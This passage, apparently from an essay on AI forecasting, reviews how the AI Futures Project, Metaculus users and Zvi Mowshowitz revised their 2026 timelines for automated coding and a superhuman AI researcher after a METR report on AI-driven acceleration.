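The AI Futures Project has a better documented record and has often revised its forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved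 the dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The November change came mainly from a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. They published the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors.

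The specialists were also following events, though much more closely than the crowd. Between March and December 2026, Metaculus users moved their median date more than two years earlier, and the question's page lists the AI Futures Project's update among the factors pointing to an earlier date. The two forecasts therefore aren't independent, and their recent movement in the same direction is weak confirmation of either.

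In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Mowshowitz thinks many of those who changed their dates after the METR report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.
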